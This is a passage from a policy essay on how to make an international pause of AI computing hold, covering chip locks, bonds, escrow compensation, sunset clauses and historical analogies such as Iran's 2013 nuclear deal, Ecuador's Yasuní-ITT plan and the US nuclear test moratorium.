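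Suppose that in month 12 each body has a 50 percent chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. A restart requires all three to sign, so the chance of one is 12.5 percent. If two signatures were enough, it would be 50 percent. But requiring unanimity also blocks some restarts that should happen. If the research succeeds and each body has a 90 percent chance of accepting the evidence, there is a 73 percent chance that all three accept it and a 97 percent chance that at least two do.

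The assumption of independence is doubtful. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the United Nations' regular budget, and they would have influence over almost any international body that could do this job. If both wanted their machines back, all three bodies would face the same pressure at once, and the chance of a restart would be closer to 50 percent than to 12.5 percent.

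Buterin suggests in *d/acc* that the chip could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter. A state that coerced the signers would then publicly restart everyone's machines, so coercion would be nearly useless for gaining a secret lead. This requirement would not stop a government that only wants to rescue its lenders, because such a government doesn't mind if everyone else restarts too.

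States could also bypass the signers by removing the locks or building chips without them. Buterin expects random inspections to detect this. Patell and Guest point out that the locks already used on nuclear weapons (permissive action links) prevent an individual from firing a weapon without authorization but don't restrain the military as a whole. A lock on AI chips would have to withstand the whole state, including its engineers, factories and courts. Most states can't make advanced chips, so they would have to defeat the locks on the ones they already owned. The few states that can make them, or can pressure the companies that do, are also the most likely to fear a rival.

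The bodies would have to sign every week in normal times as well. Even if each published its signature on time in 99.9 percent of weeks, the chance of at least one missed signature in a year would be about 14 percent. After one or two accidental shutdowns, governments would want an emergency bypass, which they could also use to end a deliberate halt.

A single signer would also have great bargaining power. When owners are losing $8 billion a month, the last body yet to sign could ask for money or influence in return. Buterin's requirement that at least one body have no military ties does not address this.

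### Rigidity and escape clauses

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A crew that never unties him is safe from the Sirens but would also ignore him if he saw rocks ahead.

Economists studied this trade-off in monetary policy. A government may be tempted to create surprise inflation because it briefly raises employment. People learn to expect it, and the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. But the banker should also care about employment, because one who cared only about inflation would respond badly to shocks that threaten jobs.

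A pause agency can be too tough in the same way. Suppose the owners expect an early restart and keep buying chips, so that month m costs 2 + 0.15m. An agency that multiplies costs by 0.8 would still hold out through month 20. Owners who understand this cancel their orders, and the cost falls back to 2 + 0.1m. But at that cost the agency would continue the halt until month 30, and by the original planner's weights the halt would gain 13.5 units instead of 19. That is slightly better than the 12.35 units from the halt in which owners kept buying, but worse than the 16.2 from the halt that a government with a weight of 1.25 ended after month 12. A law that capped the agency's halt at 20 months would secure the full 19.

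The law would still be too rigid if something unexpected happened before month 20. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann modeled a government that can overrule its central banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. She found that the best penalty is above zero but finite. The banker then decides freely in ordinary times, but in a severe shock he gives the government what it wants so that it has no need to overrule him.

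A bond can work as this kind of escape clause if it is the right size. Suppose that news in month 12 makes the last eight months of the halt less valuable. The original planner would end the halt if the value of those months fell below their cost of 29.2. A government with a weight of 1.25 and a bond of 5 would end it if the value fell below 31.5, so a small piece of good news could serve as a pretext. A bond of 7.3 would lower the government's threshold to 29.2, the same as the planner's. A bond of 20 would lower it to 16.5, and the government would waste resources by continuing the halt when the value was between 16.5 and 29.2.

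The best bond therefore equals the extra weight on costs (0.25) multiplied by the remaining cost (29.2), or 7.3. This is larger than the 4.5 that would keep the government to the halt if there were no news. In practice nobody can measure the extra weight this precisely, but the calculation shows that a bond can be too large as well as too small.

### A device that the government can repeal

Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) objects to contracts that penalize a central banker for inflation. A government that wants inflation won't want to enforce the penalty, so the contract only moves the problem from the bank to the government.

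Companies are easier to bind than national governments. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a firm that builds general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable minimum standards for both can make the product safer and leave both firms better off, because each can rely on the other's effort. The standards bind the firms because the model assumes strict penalties for violations, but a national government that halts AI computing has no regulator above it to impose such penalties.

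Australia repealed its carbon price despite a provision that might have made repeal expensive. From July 2012, large polluters had to pay 23 Australian dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. The law made carbon permits personal property, which led to warnings that a later government might owe compensation if it abolished them. Tony Abbott, the conservative opposition leader, campaigned on repeal and won the election of September 2013. Parliament abolished the carbon price on July 17, 2014, before companies were due to begin trading permits freely in July 2015.

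McCallum's objection fits this case well. The property rule was part of an ordinary law, which was repealed before companies had built up the permits that might have made repeal expensive. The carbon price also had few defenders with money at stake. Households had received tax cuts to offset their higher bills, but Abbott promised they could keep the cuts, so they stood to gain from repeal.

Even so, the repeal took ten months. Australian senators serve staggered terms, so the old majority stayed in the Senate and blocked the repeal until new members took their seats in July 2014. A ten-month delay matters little to a climate policy meant to last for decades, but it would cover half of a 20-month halt. The carbon price lasted two years, as long as the longest soft pause that Buterin proposes, though it was much easier to bear than a halt because polluters could pay a fee and keep operating.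 The Senate also refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a state-owned green investment bank from the same package of laws, which had staff, borrowers and projects under way and proved harder to remove than the carbon price.

So moving the problem can help if the new decision takes longer, happens in public or needs the consent of more people. McCallum also argued that a central bank doesn't need a device to resist temptation, because it can see where surprise inflation leads and decline to create it. The nuclear test moratorium gives his view some support, since the United States did not test for 20 months after declaring itself free to do so.

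Most of the evidence on delegation comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with no visible loss of growth or employment. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered a wider group of countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments often replaced the central bank's governor. A pause agency would be independent only in law if the government could dismiss its director.

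Critics doubt that central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen (1993), in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation*, argued that financial firms dislike inflation, and that countries where these firms are powerful get both an independent central bank and low inflation. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that independence explained little once they controlled for other differences, such as openness to trade.

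If Posen is right, a pause agency would struggle, because the powerful industries affected by a halt would want it to fail, whereas an independent central bank has a powerful industry on its side. The agency would also be new, without the reputation that an old central bank has built over decades.

### Slower restarts and weaker threats

A device that delays a restart can also encourage a rival to cheat. In Gan's game, a country refrains from a secret breakout because it expects the other to restart in time. Any months that a government needs for votes, notice or signatures come out of its response window. Gan calculates how long the agreement can last with different delays:

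| Delay before machines restart | Catch-up time the agreement needs, in months | Last month it can hold | Last month at half the inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 month | 7.89 | 14.8 | 30.6 |
| 2 months | 8.89 | 10.9 | 25.4 |

At the standard inspection cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement has to end early enough to make up for the lost month, and the rival's catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause.

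By the same calculation, an agreement that required three months' notice of withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, would end around month 7. A delay of more than about 5.1 months would rule out an agreement from the start, so the six months' notice that the 1972 treaty on missile defenses required would be too long.

With no new chips during a soft pause and a loss of 0.5 for each country, the agreement would need 13.6 of the rival's roughly 15 months of catch-up time, leaving about 1.4 months for delay. Three international bodies might struggle to investigate an accusation of cheating and agree on an answer that quickly.

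Under Buterin's lock, a country that used the signatures to respond to a breakout would also switch on the cheater's locked machines. The threat of doing so may still be enough in Gan's game, where the prospect of an open race deters the cheater. But a government might hesitate to request the signatures if it knew they would also help its rival, and the rival could rely on that hesitation.

But the lock would also slow some cheaters. If a rival needed three months to get around the locks on its own machines and the signers needed two months to respond, the response window would be a month longer than without any lock. However, a rival with hidden chips that never had the lock would lose no time.

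A bond largely avoids the conflict, because a government can post the money in a foreign account and still keep its data centers ready to run. It would lose a large sum if it restarted them without cause. A bond therefore suits a halt between rivals better than a long notice period does, although a government that was afraid enough would restart anyway.

Governments could also write any of these devices to lapse if inspectors confirm a rival's breakout. A government could then restart to answer the rival, but not to rescue its country's lenders. Owners could no longer win a restart by pointing to their losses, so they would have a strong incentive to look for evidence of foreign cheating. Inspectors would have to be able to reject that evidence when it is unsound.

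## Compensation held in escrow

A bond makes it expensive for a government to restart the machines, but owners, lenders and host regions keep losing money during the halt and asking for the machines back. Governments could pay these groups to wait. They could put the money in escrow before the halt, with a third party holding it until stated conditions are met. An escrow can also hold each government's bond as a deposit.

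| | Monthly payments | Government deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Governments, or AI companies through a levy | Each government that joins the halt |
| Who gets the money | Owners, lenders and host regions | The government that paid it in |
| What releases it | Each month with the machines off | Progress toward the agreed end date |
| Who certifies release | Inspectors at the data centers | Inspectors whom no member government controls |
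| What an early restart does | Stops the payments | Forfeits whatever the holder still has |

### Paying owners to wait

Suppose an owner would gain $200 million a month by restarting a campus. If the escrow pays it $1 billion on the first day, the owner can pay its lenders for longer, but a restart is still worth $200 million a month. If the escrow instead pays $150 million for every month the machines stay off, a restart gains the owner only $50 million a month, because restarting ends the payments.

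Smaller payments could also help. The company with the $7 billion loan needs $67.5 million a month for interest and upkeep if its lenders postpone the principal. For 40 such campuses, that comes to $2.7 billion a month, or $54 billion over 20 months. If the lenders also waived the income test in their contracts, these payments would prevent most defaults. They would also reduce the owners' combined gain from a restart from $8 billion a month to $5.3 billion. In the earlier lobbying example, a company with three of the campuses would pay for a $50 million campaign by itself because its share of the expected benefit was $60 million. The payments would lower that share to about $40 million, so the company would need partners.

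Companies with small reserves would need money within two months, so the escrow could start paying interest in the second month. Counties like Loudoun would need money mainly in the second year, so their support could start around the thirteenth month. Laid-off workers would need help immediately, though the low demand for BP's rig-worker fund in 2010 suggests their claims might be modest.

In the 20-month example, the government ends the halt after month 12 because its weight on costs has risen from 1 to 1.25. Suppose the extra 0.25 comes entirely from people with uncompensated losses, and shrinks in proportion as the escrow covers them. Full coverage then brings the weight back to 1 and restores the 20-month halt. Partial coverage does nearly as well:

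| Share of losses covered | Weight on costs | Last month of the halt | Gain at the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 12 | 16.2 |
| 50 percent | 1.125 | 15 | 18 |
| 80 percent | 1.05 | 18 | 18.9 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 20 | 19 |

These gains leave out the cost of raising and distributing the money. Full coverage for 20 months would pay out 61 units to recover the 2.8 that an early end would lose. If taxes and administration wasted more than about 5 percent of the money, the government would do better to accept the shorter halt. Covering half the losses, and only in months 13 to 15, would pay out 5.1 units and recover 1.8. That would be worthwhile even if a third of the money were wasted. But it assumes owners who received nothing for a year would stop lobbying as soon as the payments began. It also assumes that the benefits of the halt build up evenly. If they arrived only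 at the end, losing the last few months could waste the whole halt, and a government could justify paying far more.

The contract also has to specify what happens to unspent money. After month 12, the escrow for the 40 campuses would still hold $21.6 billion for the remaining eight months. If the treasury got that sum back after a restart, the finance ministry would have a new reason to want one. Sending the money to an unrelated cause, such as disaster relief, would remove that incentive, but it would not give the government a reason to continue the halt, since the treasury would lose the money either way. A deposit that the government got back only by completing the halt would give it a reason to continue.

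### A deposit returned in steps

Deposits also address a weakness of any halt with a known end date. In the last month, a country has no later cooperation to lose by cheating, so it cheats. Both countries can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the month before either, and so on back to the first month. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) shows that a deposit can prevent this. Each player pays a sum to a neutral holder every period and gets the total back at the end if nobody has cheated. The first player to cheat loses its deposits, so cheating carries a penalty even in the last period. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by cheating although both would be better off if both cooperated, two or three periods can be enough for this to work.

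Earlier proposals for climate treaties asked for the whole deposit at the start. Salizzoni and colleagues prefer to collect it as late as possible, because money locked away early costs the player more. Paying in equal monthly amounts ties up the money for about half as long, on average, as paying everything on the first day. But their players never change how they weigh costs and benefits. A government whose weight on costs rises to 1.25 would refuse to start paying in month 13, so it has to pay before its priorities shift.

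The holder can return the money gradually. *The security deposit for finitely repeated Prisoner's dilemma* (2014) proposes reducing the deposit as stages pass without cheating. In the 20-month example, the deposit must always be at least as large as what the government would gain by quitting, which gives this schedule:

| After month | Deposit that must remain | Amount the holder can return |
|---|---|---|
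| 12 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 13 | 4.375 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 4.125 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 2.625 | 0.625 |
| 18 | 1.875 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

The installments have to grow because each month of the halt costs more than the one before. Eight equal installments of 0.5625 would fail, although they would look fairer. The government would continue through month 16, when the installment still exceeds the month's perceived cost. Month 17 feels 0.625 units worse than stopping, which is more than the installment, so the government would quit and give up the remaining 2.25 units.

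Combining the two uses of escrow also reduces the deposit needed. If monthly payments covered half of all losses and lowered the weight to 1.125, the government would need to deposit less than 1.4 units, instead of 4.5, to reach month 20.

### The holder's job

In *Refundable Deposits*, the holder must observe what every player does, keep the money safe, and follow a refund rule it announced beforehand. Following the rule can't bankrupt the holder, because it never returns more to a player than that player paid in. The players have to trust the holder, but not each other.

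Compliance with a halt of AI computing would be difficult to observe. A bank holding the money can't tell whether a data center is running, so it would need reports from inspectors. The refund rule also punishes whoever cheated first, so if two countries restarted in the same week, each would accuse the other, and the inspectors would have to establish which restarted first.

Salizzoni and colleagues leave open who gets a forfeited deposit, but suggest either the other players or whoever holds the deposits in escrow. In a halt between two powers, the only other player would be the rival, which would then profit from provoking an exit. An escrow holder that could keep the money would profit from an unfavorable inspection report. Giving the money to an unrelated cause would be safer here too.

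A country might also try to take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest point out that this is harder if the holder can destroy the assets as soon as it notices a violation, because the country would have to attack its rival and the holder at the same time.

### Iran's frozen oil money

The interim nuclear deal of November 2013 between Iran and six world powers had features of both a deposit and monthly payments. Sanctions had frozen Iranian money in foreign banks, and the United States agreed to let Iran have $4.2 billion of it in installments while Iran limited its nuclear program. From January 20, 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and had to dilute or convert the stock it already had. Uranium at that level is much closer to weapons grade than the 5 percent Iran could still produce.

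OFAC, the sanctions office of the US Treasury, published the timetable in OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014). Every installment depended on Iran keeping its commitments, and three also required confirmation from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors were in Iran:

| Date in 2014 | Installment | What the IAEA had to confirm |
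|---|---|---|
| February 1 | $550 million | |
| March 1 | $450 million | Iran had diluted half of the uranium it had to dilute |
| March 7 | $550 million | |
| April 10 | $550 million | |
| April 15 | $450 million | Iran had diluted all of it |
| May 14 | $550 million | |
| June 17 | $550 million | |
| July 20 | $550 million | Iran had met all of its commitments |

The Jordan Times reported that the first installment went to a Swiss bank account. By mid-April, Iran said it had received four transfers totaling $2.1 billion, according to Reuters' *Iran Expects Next Payment Under Nuclear Deal, Confirming Compliance* (2014). On August 9, almost three weeks after the eighth installment was due, an Iranian news agency reported that it had arrived, according to Iran Watch (2014). India had paid it through the central bank of the United Arab Emirates.

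A foreign bank that released an installment without written notice from the US government risked sanctions itself, so banks had reason to wait. A similar delay during an AI halt would matter more, because a company with six weeks of cash might default while its bank waited for notice.

The nuclear limits held. In July 2014 the parties extended the deal to November 24, as the Treasury announced in OFAC's *Extension of the Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). They later extended it again, and a full agreement replaced it after July 2015.

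It is harder to say how much the installments contributed. Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* put Iran's foreign currency at about $100 billion, most of it still inaccessible because of sanctions, and its economy about 25 percent below where its earlier growth would have taken it. Iran probably complied mostly in the hope of getting the rest of its money and selling oil freely again. The installments were almost equal, which would be a poor schedule if the deposit were the only incentive, but the much larger sum still withheld gave Iran a reason to continue after the eighth.

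The deal was also easier to pay for than a halt of AI computing would be, because Iran's 20 percent enrichment earned no income that the installments had to replace. The money went to the government that controlled the centrifuges, while payments to AI companies would influence a government only indirectly, by reducing the pressure on it.

Only Iran had money at stake. The United States could revoke the relief whenever it judged that Iran had broken its commitments, and it had no deposit to lose when it left the full agreement in 2018. An escrow for a halt between rivals would need money from both sides.

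### Ecuador's unsold oil

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil in the ground indefinitely. The oil was a fifth of the country's reserves and lay in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini fields in Yasuní National Park, so the plan became known as Yasuní-ITT. Correa asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would give up, according to a paper from the Convention on Biological Diversity.

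Ecuador and the United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund for the money on August 3, 2010 (UNDP, 2013). UBC's *Yasuní-ITT Project in Ecuador* describes a plan for donors to pay about $350 million a year for ten years. In return, donors would get certificates for the carbon dioxide that the oil would have released. Ecuador hoped they could use these certificates in Europe's carbon market.

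In April 2013, Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) put the total raised at around a tenth of the target. By August, according to Amazon Watch, the fund had collected $13 million and had another $116 million in pledges, which together came to less than half of the April figure. The fundraising campaign had cost about $7 million.

Correa ended the plan on August 15 and asked the legislature to allow drilling. In a speech quoted by PBS (2013), he said "we weren't asking for charity" but for shared responsibility. Polls at the time found that 90 percent of Ecuadorians wanted the oil left alone. Drilling went ahead, and wells in the fields began producing in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 percent of voters chose to stop the drilling, this time without any payment from abroad.

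Olson's argument applies to the donors, since every country would benefit from lower emissions whether or not it paid. They also had reason to doubt the bargain, since Ecuador promised to leave the oil alone forever in return for about a decade of payments. After the last payment, a later president would have had the same reason to drill as before. Correa may also have wanted the oil money all along and used the donors' failure as an excuse.

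A 20-month halt avoids the mismatch in length, because the payments can last as long as the commitment. But the fundraising problem would remain if governments relied on pledges. They should count only money that the escrow holder has received, and the holder should have the full amount before the machines stop. Otherwise, owners will expect payments to end around the time the deposited money runs out, and will prepare to restart then.

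### Overbuilding

Compensation could also make the problem bigger before the halt begins. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) studied government compensation for land taken for public projects. They found that paying nothing is efficient, and paying the full value is not, if the decision to take the land doesn't depend on how the owner uses it. An owner who expects full payment ignores the risk that the government will take the land, and so builds things that the public will later have to buy and perhaps demolish.

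The same can happen with a data center. Suppose a campus costs $10 billion to build and would earn $200 million a month after running costs for five years, or $12 billion in total, ignoring interest. A 20-month halt would cost it $4 billion of that. If the chance of a halt is 60 percent, the campus would earn $9.6 billion on average, so the owner wouldn't build it. If escrow would replace all lost income, the owner would expect the full $12 billion and build. Even covering only interest and upkeep, $1.35 billion over the 20 months, would raise the expected income to about $10.4 billion, enough for the owner to build. If the chance of a halt were 10 percent, the owner would build with or without compensation.

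Refusing to pay doesn't always solve the problem. Blume and colleagues found that if owners' investments can influence the government's decision, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. AI companies might build more to make a halt too expensive to order, as the nuclear executive hoped to do with steel and concrete.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the overbuilding result. In his model, landowners invest efficiently whatever the compensation rule, but they also authorize how much land the government acquires. Data center owners would have much less say over a halt, and other taxpayers would probably share the bill, so the worry about overbuilding seems to fit a halt better than Miceli's result does.

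A levy on new data centers would remove much of the incentive to overbuild. In the example, where the chance of a halt is 60 percent, a fair premium for full coverage of $4 billion would be $2.4 billion. An owner paying that into the escrow would again expect only $9.6 billion after the levy and would not build. The levy would also fill the fund before a halt. However, nobody knows the real chance of a halt. If it were 60 percent and the premium assumed 10 percent, the incentive to overbuild would remain and the fund would fall far short.

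Governments could also refuse to compensate owners for chips bought after a set date. That date should fall before governments announce the rule, like the backdated start of Loudoun's pause, because a future date would prompt a rush to buy. The rule would discourage owners from stockpiling chips during the halt, but it would leave recent buyers uncompensated and angry.

The holder would still need to know what each claim is worth, and owners have an incentive to exaggerate their losses. A flat monthly rate for each type of chip, published before the halt, would avoid most arguments and stop owners from raising their claims by borrowing more. It would overpay some owners and underpay others. Owners who thought they deserved more could go to arbitration after the restart, so that disputes would not delay the monthly payments.

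### Owners who come to like the halt

Payments that are too generous would turn owners into supporters of a longer halt. An owner would rather stay idle if the payment exceeds the surplus it would earn by restarting. A payment of $67.5 million a month seems well below that level for a campus with a monthly surplus of $200 million. But if demand weakened and the campus could earn only $110 million a month, against running costs of $50 million, the surplus would fall to $60 million and the owner would make more by keeping it idle.

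The weakest companies would reach this point first. Lenders to a neocloud that investors expect to fail might also prefer 20 months of guaranteed interest to the income of a struggling business. They could fund studies of AI's dangers, just as other lenders fund studies of its benefits, and the government would again hear safety arguments from people with money at stake.

The simplest protection is a final payment date that nobody can change. If the escrow stops paying after month 20, whether or not the halt continues, no recipient gains from an extension. Governments that later had good reasons to extend the halt would have to raise new money, and would face uncompensated owners until they did.

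### What money can do about a rival

Monthly payments do nothing about fear of a rival. A deposit can help, but only if it is enormous.

In Gan's game, a successful breakout pays 3.2, cooperation 2.5 and being caught in time 1.0. Suppose each country also deposits an amount D and loses it if inspectors find its secret program in time. Being caught is then worth 1.0 − D, and the chance of being caught only has to reach 0.7/(2.2 + D). Ignoring the cost of tying up the money, the result is:

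| Deposit | Response window the agreement needs | Last month it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 months | About 20 |
| 1 | 4.4 months | About 31 |

In the game, a government values control of the future at 4, so a deposit of 1 is a quarter of that value. No government is likely to hand over that much. A deposit of 0.1, a fortieth of the value of control, would extend the agreement by only a month or two.

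Even a huge deposit would not necessarily reassure the other side. With a deposit of 1, the countries could deter cheating with about a third less inspection than without one, and they might make that cut to save money. A country that cheated anyway would then succeed about 78 percent of the time instead of 68 percent. The deposit makes cheating less tempting, but a government that already believes its rival will cheat would be in more danger than before. To reassure that government, the countries would have to keep inspections at their original level.

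## Automatic expiry, exit tests and renewal votes

An escrow that stops paying after month 20 works best if everyone knows whether the machines will restart in month 21. A government can choose among four basic rules for ending a halt. A fixed date allows the machines to run again on a day named at the start. An exit test allows them to run again once a named judge certifies that a stated condition has been met, such as having a working method for controlling advanced AI. With a renewal vote, the halt ends after a short term, perhaps six months, unless the legislature votes for another. With a repeal vote, the halt stays in force until the legislature votes to end it.

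Fixed end dates and renewal votes are both sunsets, because the halt ends if nobody acts. A fixed end date covers the whole period the government thinks it needs, while renewal votes require a new decision every few months.

| Rule | Owners and lenders | Host regions | Rivals | If politicians deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Can plan loans and chip orders around one day | Know which budgets will be short | Know when everyone will restart | Halt ends on the date |
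| Exit test | Gain by influencing the judge | Cannot plan unless the result is predictable | May suspect the judge of favoring the other side | Halt lasts until the judge decides |
| Renewal vote | Need to block only one vote | Can plan one term ahead | Look for signs that the other side will leave | Halt ends with the current term |
| Repeal vote | Must win a majority for restarting | Cannot tell how long to save for | May have to wait indefinitely | Halt continues |

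Buterin's lock resembles a repeal vote that has to be unanimous, so a disagreement among the three bodies prolongs the halt.

### When politicians disagree

Suppose a law has to pass two chambers, and each has a 70 percent chance of favoring the halt, independently of the other. Both favor it 49 percent of the time, both oppose it 9 percent of the time, and they disagree the remaining 42 percent. With the same legislative preferences, the halt has a 49 percent chance of surviving if both chambers must vote to renew it, and a 91 percent chance if it continues unless both vote to repeal it.

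In the 20-month example, a chamber that gives costs a weight of 1 wants to stop after month 20. A chamber with a weight of 1.25 wants to stop after month 12, and one with a weight of 0.8 after month 30. If the chambers could vote every month, the halt would end as follows:

| Weights of the two chambers | Renewal votes | Repeal vote | Fixed date after month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.25 | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 20 |
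| 1 and 0.8 | Month 20 | Month 30 | Month 20 |

The fixed date produces the right outcome in both cases because a deadlock keeps the halt going before month 20 and ends it afterwards. This depends on having chosen the right date. If the research turns out to need until month 30 and is worth nothing before then, both chambers have to agree to an extension for the halt to last that long.

They might well agree. At the end of month 12, the chamber with a weight of 1.25 would abandon this longer program, as before, but the other chamber can block an early restart. By the end of month 16, the remaining cost to the first chamber has fallen to 76.1 units, less than the benefit of 80, so it would also prefer to finish.

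American law has used both votes to renew a measure and votes to end one. From 1982, Congress banned new oil leases off much of the coast through a clause in its yearly spending bills. The ban survived for more than 25 years, partly because a legislator who wanted to remove the clause had to hold up a bill that funded the government. Congress let it lapse in 2008, after gasoline passed $4 a gallon. A national emergency, by contrast, doesn't need a vote of Congress to continue. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override him.

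### What a known date does to lobbying

The owners of the 40 idle campuses lose $8 billion a month. If the halt ends after month 20, an immediate restart is worth $160 billion to them on the first day, $64 billion after month 12 and $16 billion after month 18. Lobbying for an early restart therefore becomes less attractive as the end date approaches.

If the halt had no end date and lasted until a repeal vote, the owners might think it had a 5 percent chance of ending each month. They would then always expect to wait 20 more months, no matter how long they had already waited, so an immediate restart would still be worth $160 billion in month 18.

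Renewal votes favor organized groups. In 1981 Congress created a temporary tax credit for research spending, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The companies that claimed the credit lobbied for each extension. In the case of a halt, most of the organized groups would oppose it.

An end date reduces resistance to a halt only if people believe the halt won't be extended. New York's order on new data centers lasts one year, but most voters there still wouldn't want a data center nearby after it expires, so developers have some reason to doubt that they will get permits.

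### A restart that comes before a rival can catch up

A believed date can also protect a country against cheating. In Gan's model, a leader that has stopped while a follower secretly advances remains exposed until it restarts. It restarts when it has detected the cheating and responded, or when the pause ends on schedule, whichever comes first. To keep its lead, the leader needs

min(detection time + restart time, months left in the pause) < follower's catch-up time.

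Near the end of the pause, a follower that breaks out has too little time left to catch up with the leader, even if inspectors don't detect it. In a 36-month pause, the cutoff is month 31.8, when 4.2 months remain and a follower needs 4.2 months to catch up.

Interpolating between Gan's catch-up times gives the corresponding month for shorter pauses. The last column assumes the stock of chips stops growing, in which case his equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months.

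| Planned length | Date protects the leader from, if compute keeps doubling | Date protects the leader from, if there are no new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | First day, barely | First day |
| 20 months | About month 11 | About month 5 |
| 24 months | About month 16 | About month 9 |
| 36 months | Month 31.8 | About month 21 |

With these numbers, a one-year pause would therefore need no inspections to protect the leader from being overtaken. Longer pauses would need them mainly in the early months, when the scheduled restart is still far off. This suits a soft pause of one or two years, and is a reason to prefer one year if that is long enough.

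The protection disappears if the two governments extend the pause. If they add ten months at the end of month 20 while compute keeps growing, the follower needs only about 6.6 months to catch up, so a breakout is attractive again. Dividing the extension into short renewals doesn't help much, because the follower can count on a leader that hasn't noticed the breakout to renew. Gan does not solve the case of repeated renewals, but notes that they could also make cooperation easier, because countries that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose by cheating.

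An expiry date helps less when countries are equally capable, because any secret program immediately puts one of them ahead. Even a country that is behind and cannot overtake the leader could cheat in the last few weeks to get a head start for when the halt ends.

### A rush to restart

Everyone else can also prepare for a known end date. Chip owners can have new chips installed by then, and developers can have their largest training runs ready to begin that morning. If compute doubled every six months throughout a 20-month halt, about ten times as much would be available at the end as at the beginning.

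In Gan's model, the dangerous period starts with AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months. Countries that pause at the start of this period, while compute keeps growing, go through it faster afterwards:

| Length of joint pause | Months from restart to the most advanced AI | Net delay in months | Chance of catastrophe |
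|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 80 percent |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 5.2 | 27 percent |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 12.5 | 7 percent |
| 36 months | 3.6 | 21.6 | 2.3 percent |

The danger falls because safety research continues during the pause and protects every later system. But the last column also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programs, perhaps by disabling the other country's. If the second country also finishes its program, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

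The model is also poorly suited to judging the rush itself. Its measure of the danger of training depends on how much ability a system gains, regardless of speed, so fitting 18 months of progress into less than four adds nothing to that danger. People who fear a rush think speed is part of the problem, because inspectors, courts and legislatures would have less time to notice mistakes.

In these equations, the period after the restart would still last 18 months even if owners bought no chips during the halt. Governments could also reopen data centers a few at a time, or choose the restart date at random so that nobody knew when to have a training run ready. A random date would make stockpiling riskier, but it would also remove the certainty lenders need to wait.

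### A nine-month halt that lasted 33 years

Some temporary measures have the opposite problem and do not end. In autumn 1992, Congress banned American nuclear tests until July 1, 1993. The government could then conduct up to 15 tests if it first sent Congress a report on its plans. From October 1996, the law banned testing again unless another country tested.

The United States set off its last nuclear explosion on September 23, 1992, shortly before the ban began. When the nine months ran out, President Clinton extended the halt on condition that no other country tested. China tested in October 1993, but the United States did not resume testing. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. The ban in the 1992 law was lifted when India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, but the halt continued as a presidential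 policy.

In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume. A few days later, his energy secretary said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. By the end of that year, the United States had gone 33 years without a nuclear test explosion.

The expiry date mattered little because testing did not restart automatically when it arrived. A president who wanted a test had to order it, pay for it and accept the blame. The weapons laboratories, which had wanted more tests, received billions of dollars a year to study the arsenal with computers and smaller experiments. Their directors also report every year on whether a test is necessary, and have repeatedly found that it is not. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, so the United States was also under less pressure to test than during the 1958–61 moratorium.

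When a halt of AI computing expires, hundreds of owners could switch on their machines the same morning without being ordered to, and each would start earning money. The 1992 law is therefore weak evidence that an AI halt would continue past its expiry date.

### Canada's northern cod

Fishing boats are more like data centers, because their owners want to use them as soon as the law allows. On July 2, 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador for two years because the stock had collapsed. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work.

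The government first offered them C$225 a week. After angry protests, it raised the maximum to C$406. In 1994 it replaced this support with a C$1.9 billion program for workers across the closed Atlantic fisheries. The program was supposed to last until 1999, but far more people qualified than the government had planned for, and it ended in August 1998.

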